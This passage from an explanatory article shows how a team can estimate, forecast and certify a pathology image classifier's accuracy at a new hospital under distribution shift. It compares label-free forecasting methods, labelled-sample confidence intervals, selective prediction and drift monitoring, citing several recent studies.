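If the team knows which scanner the hospital uses, it can try simulating the change of scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated shifts with real ones in medical images. The simulations correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every model and scanner change tested, and in 83% of cases for changes in patient demographics. When several things changed at once, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95. However, a simulation covers only the changes that someone thought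 to include.

### When unlabelled images arrive

The team can now train a classifier to tell the new hospital's images from the source images. If the classifier is right more than about 59% of the time on equal numbers of new images from each, the hospital is outside the Hellinger ball in which B's error is at most 20%. For example, if it is right 75% of the time, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.37, so the Hellinger guarantee doesn't apply.

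Measured distances can still serve as a warning, although they don't give the model's accuracy on the new data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared data from a tumour classifier's original site with data from two others, using four measures of shift, with the variation within the original site as a baseline. It concluded that such measures can give early warning that the data have changed and that performance may have changed too.

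One narrower certificate needs only unlabelled images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether predictions stay the same under six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Their method sets a threshold based on how much these changes move a model's scores on a set of calibration images. It then certifies a new image if the gap between the model's two highest scores for that image exceeds the threshold. If the calibration images come from the new hospital, the chance that an image is certified and its predicted label changes under one of the six changes is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This bound held in all 84 of their runs.

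That 5% is a share of all images, so if the method certifies only a fifth of them, up to a quarter of the certified predictions could still change. A prediction can also be stable but wrong, as many were on a set of retinal scans that Kalita and Singh tested. The team can therefore make a claim about stability at this hospital, but still not about accuracy.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

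Several methods try to predict accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest averages the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this forecast is usually too optimistic. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) corrects for this on the source data. It finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of source images with confidence above $t$ equals the model's source accuracy. The forecast for the new hospital is then

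$$\hat A=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big(q_i>t\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the model's confidence on the $i$-th of $M$ new images. B is 92% accurate on the source data, so 92% of source images are above the threshold. If 81% of the new hospital's images are above it, the forecast is 81%.

Another approach uses agreement between models. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that if models show accuracy on the line, the rates at which pairs of them agree on familiar and new data often fall on nearly the same line. A practitioner can therefore draw the line from agreement rates, which can be measured without labels, and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its source accuracy.

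These forecasts can be fairly close. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained a skin-lesion classifier on one dataset and forecast its accuracy at seven other institutions. Forecasts from raw confidence were off by 20.8 percentage points on average, those from ATC by 8.3, and those from their own method, MOVAL, by 3.9. MOVAL calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several estimates. They combined different estimates for different tasks, which may make MOVAL's figure somewhat optimistic.

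*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 18 test sets. The average error was 12.3 points for raw confidence, about 8.5 for ATC, and 14.9 for using the agreement rate between models directly as the forecast. The paper's own method, FRAP, checks a classifier's predictions against a blend of those predictions and CLIP's. It had the lowest average error, 6.5 points, but was off by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where raw confidence was off by only 2.0.

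### Where the forecasts fail

*ODP-Bench* (2025) is the largest comparison. Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models with many architectures. Some methods give a score instead of an accuracy, so for each dataset they measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and their real accuracies. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

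ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance (NI) and COTT did best overall. NI measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered. COTT uses optimal transport to compare the predicted labels on the new data with the true labels on the source data.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | NI | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
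| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 5 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (the tumour data) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Earlier studies had relied mostly on artificial corruptions. Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR images, but only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet images and two on a smaller version of those. On the tumour data, agreement and NI tended to rank the better models lower, so a team choosing a tumour classifier by either score would have done worse than one choosing at random.

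The methods also failed on CheXpert and two other datasets where the test images come from a single group that contradicts a shortcut, such as blond men when most blond people in the training data are women. Models misclassify such images with high confidence. Each of these test sets contains only one class, which could also impair some methods. But five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 when Yu and colleagues tested them on single classes of PACS, without a planted shortcut. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

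The earlier example with shape and colour shows why. Two models that use only colour agree on every image, including in the reversed domain, where both are wrong 90% of the time. If the reversed domain has the same mix of images as the source data, no method can detect the change without labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports 180 comparisons between cases constructed to be indistinguishable without labels. As expected, the label-free methods gave identical outputs for both cases in every comparison.

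Unlabelled data can also help a practitioner choose between models without knowing how accurate any of them is, though even the best may be too inaccurate to use. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at other hospitals. Its best rank correlation with their real performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only two adjacent models were in the wrong order.

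For the illustrative hospital, the forecast for B is 81% accuracy, just above the required 80%. Past errors of 4 to 8 points suggest that the real accuracy could easily be below 80%, and far below if a shortcut has reversed. A certificate, by contrast, can't be wrong inside its ball, but its bound may be far from the real error, and the hospital may be outside the ball. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible under arbitrary shifts and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

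### What 100 labels are worth

Pathologists now label 100 randomly chosen patches, each from a different patient, and B gets 80 right. The usual approximate 95% interval for its accuracy is

$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}}\approx0.80\pm0.08,$$

or roughly 72% to 88%. The interval looks wide beside a forecast error of 4 to 8 points, but those errors are averages and the interval covers 95% of samples. On average, an estimate from 100 labels is off by only 3.2 points when the true accuracy is 80%. By the same calculation, FRAP's average error matches that of about 24 labels, ATC's in the same comparison matches about 14, and MOVAL's on skin lesions matches about 67. Labels also remain reliable when a shortcut reverses.

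The patches must come from different patients because errors on patches from the same slide tend to occur together. With ten patches from each of ten slides and an error correlation of 0.3 within each slide, the interval would widen to about ±15 points.

B made 20 errors, too many to show that it meets the limit. To claim an error rate below 20% with 95% confidence, the team would need at most 13 errors in 100. A model with a true error rate of 10% would pass that test about 88% of the time. If B had passed, the team could have made that claim to the hospital without needing a radius or a distance. The claim would not extend to another hospital or to next year's slides.

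### Letting the model answer only when it is confident

The team could label more patches, or it could use *selective prediction*, which means using B only for its most confident predictions and leaving the rest to pathologists. *Precision* is then the share of those confident predictions that are correct, and *coverage* is the share of all cases that B handles.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how many labels it takes to certify precision. If the limit on the error rate is $\alpha$ and the allowed failure probability is $\gamma$, a rule that made $E$ errors on $n$ answered cases passes when

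$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le E\big)\le\gamma.$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent cases with error rate $\alpha$. Certifying 90% precision with 95% confidence takes at least 29 answered cases, and with exactly 29, all must be correct. The earlier requirement of 29 domains comes from the same calculation. A rule with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

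Certifying 50 groups of patients separately would take 450 cases per group if the rule's true error were 5%, but 13,407 if it were 9%, because the error would be so close to the limit. A classifier's accuracy also limits the share of cases that can be certified at a given precision. For a skin-lesion classifier that was right 86% of the time, Priye and colleagues could certify 80% precision for all cases, but 90% precision for only 52% of them.

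Suppose B's most confident predictions cover 60% of the hospital's patches. The team fixes the confidence threshold, labels 200 new patches above it and finds ten errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of so few errors would be about 0.8%, so the rule passes. The team can now deploy B for patches above the threshold, with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the answers it gives at this hospital are correct.

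### When the data change again

That certificate covers only the distribution the labelled patches came from. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of a shift on models that sort customers' messages by intent, with a precision target of 90%. When the share of messages that fit no category rose to 30%, the precision of the rule set before the shift fell to 75.3%. This is a label shift, so reweighting the calibration data to the new proportions can correct for it. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the rule then answered only 45.5% of messages. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

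Conditional shift was harder to correct. Priye and colleagues simulated it by turning some confident correct answers into errors while leaving the messages unchanged, so reweighting by the inputs could not help. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no run could certify any rule, and the system stopped answering.

They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for problems at 40 points. For a conditional shift of 2.5%, it caught only 11.3% of cases within 2,000 probes. Small changes in error take many labels to detect. For example, a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error from 5% to 7.5%. If the hospital labels 5% of the cases B answers, B will have answered almost 11,000 before there are enough labels for the test. So if the hospital plans to change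 its stain, the team should label a sample of the new slides before B handles any more slides.
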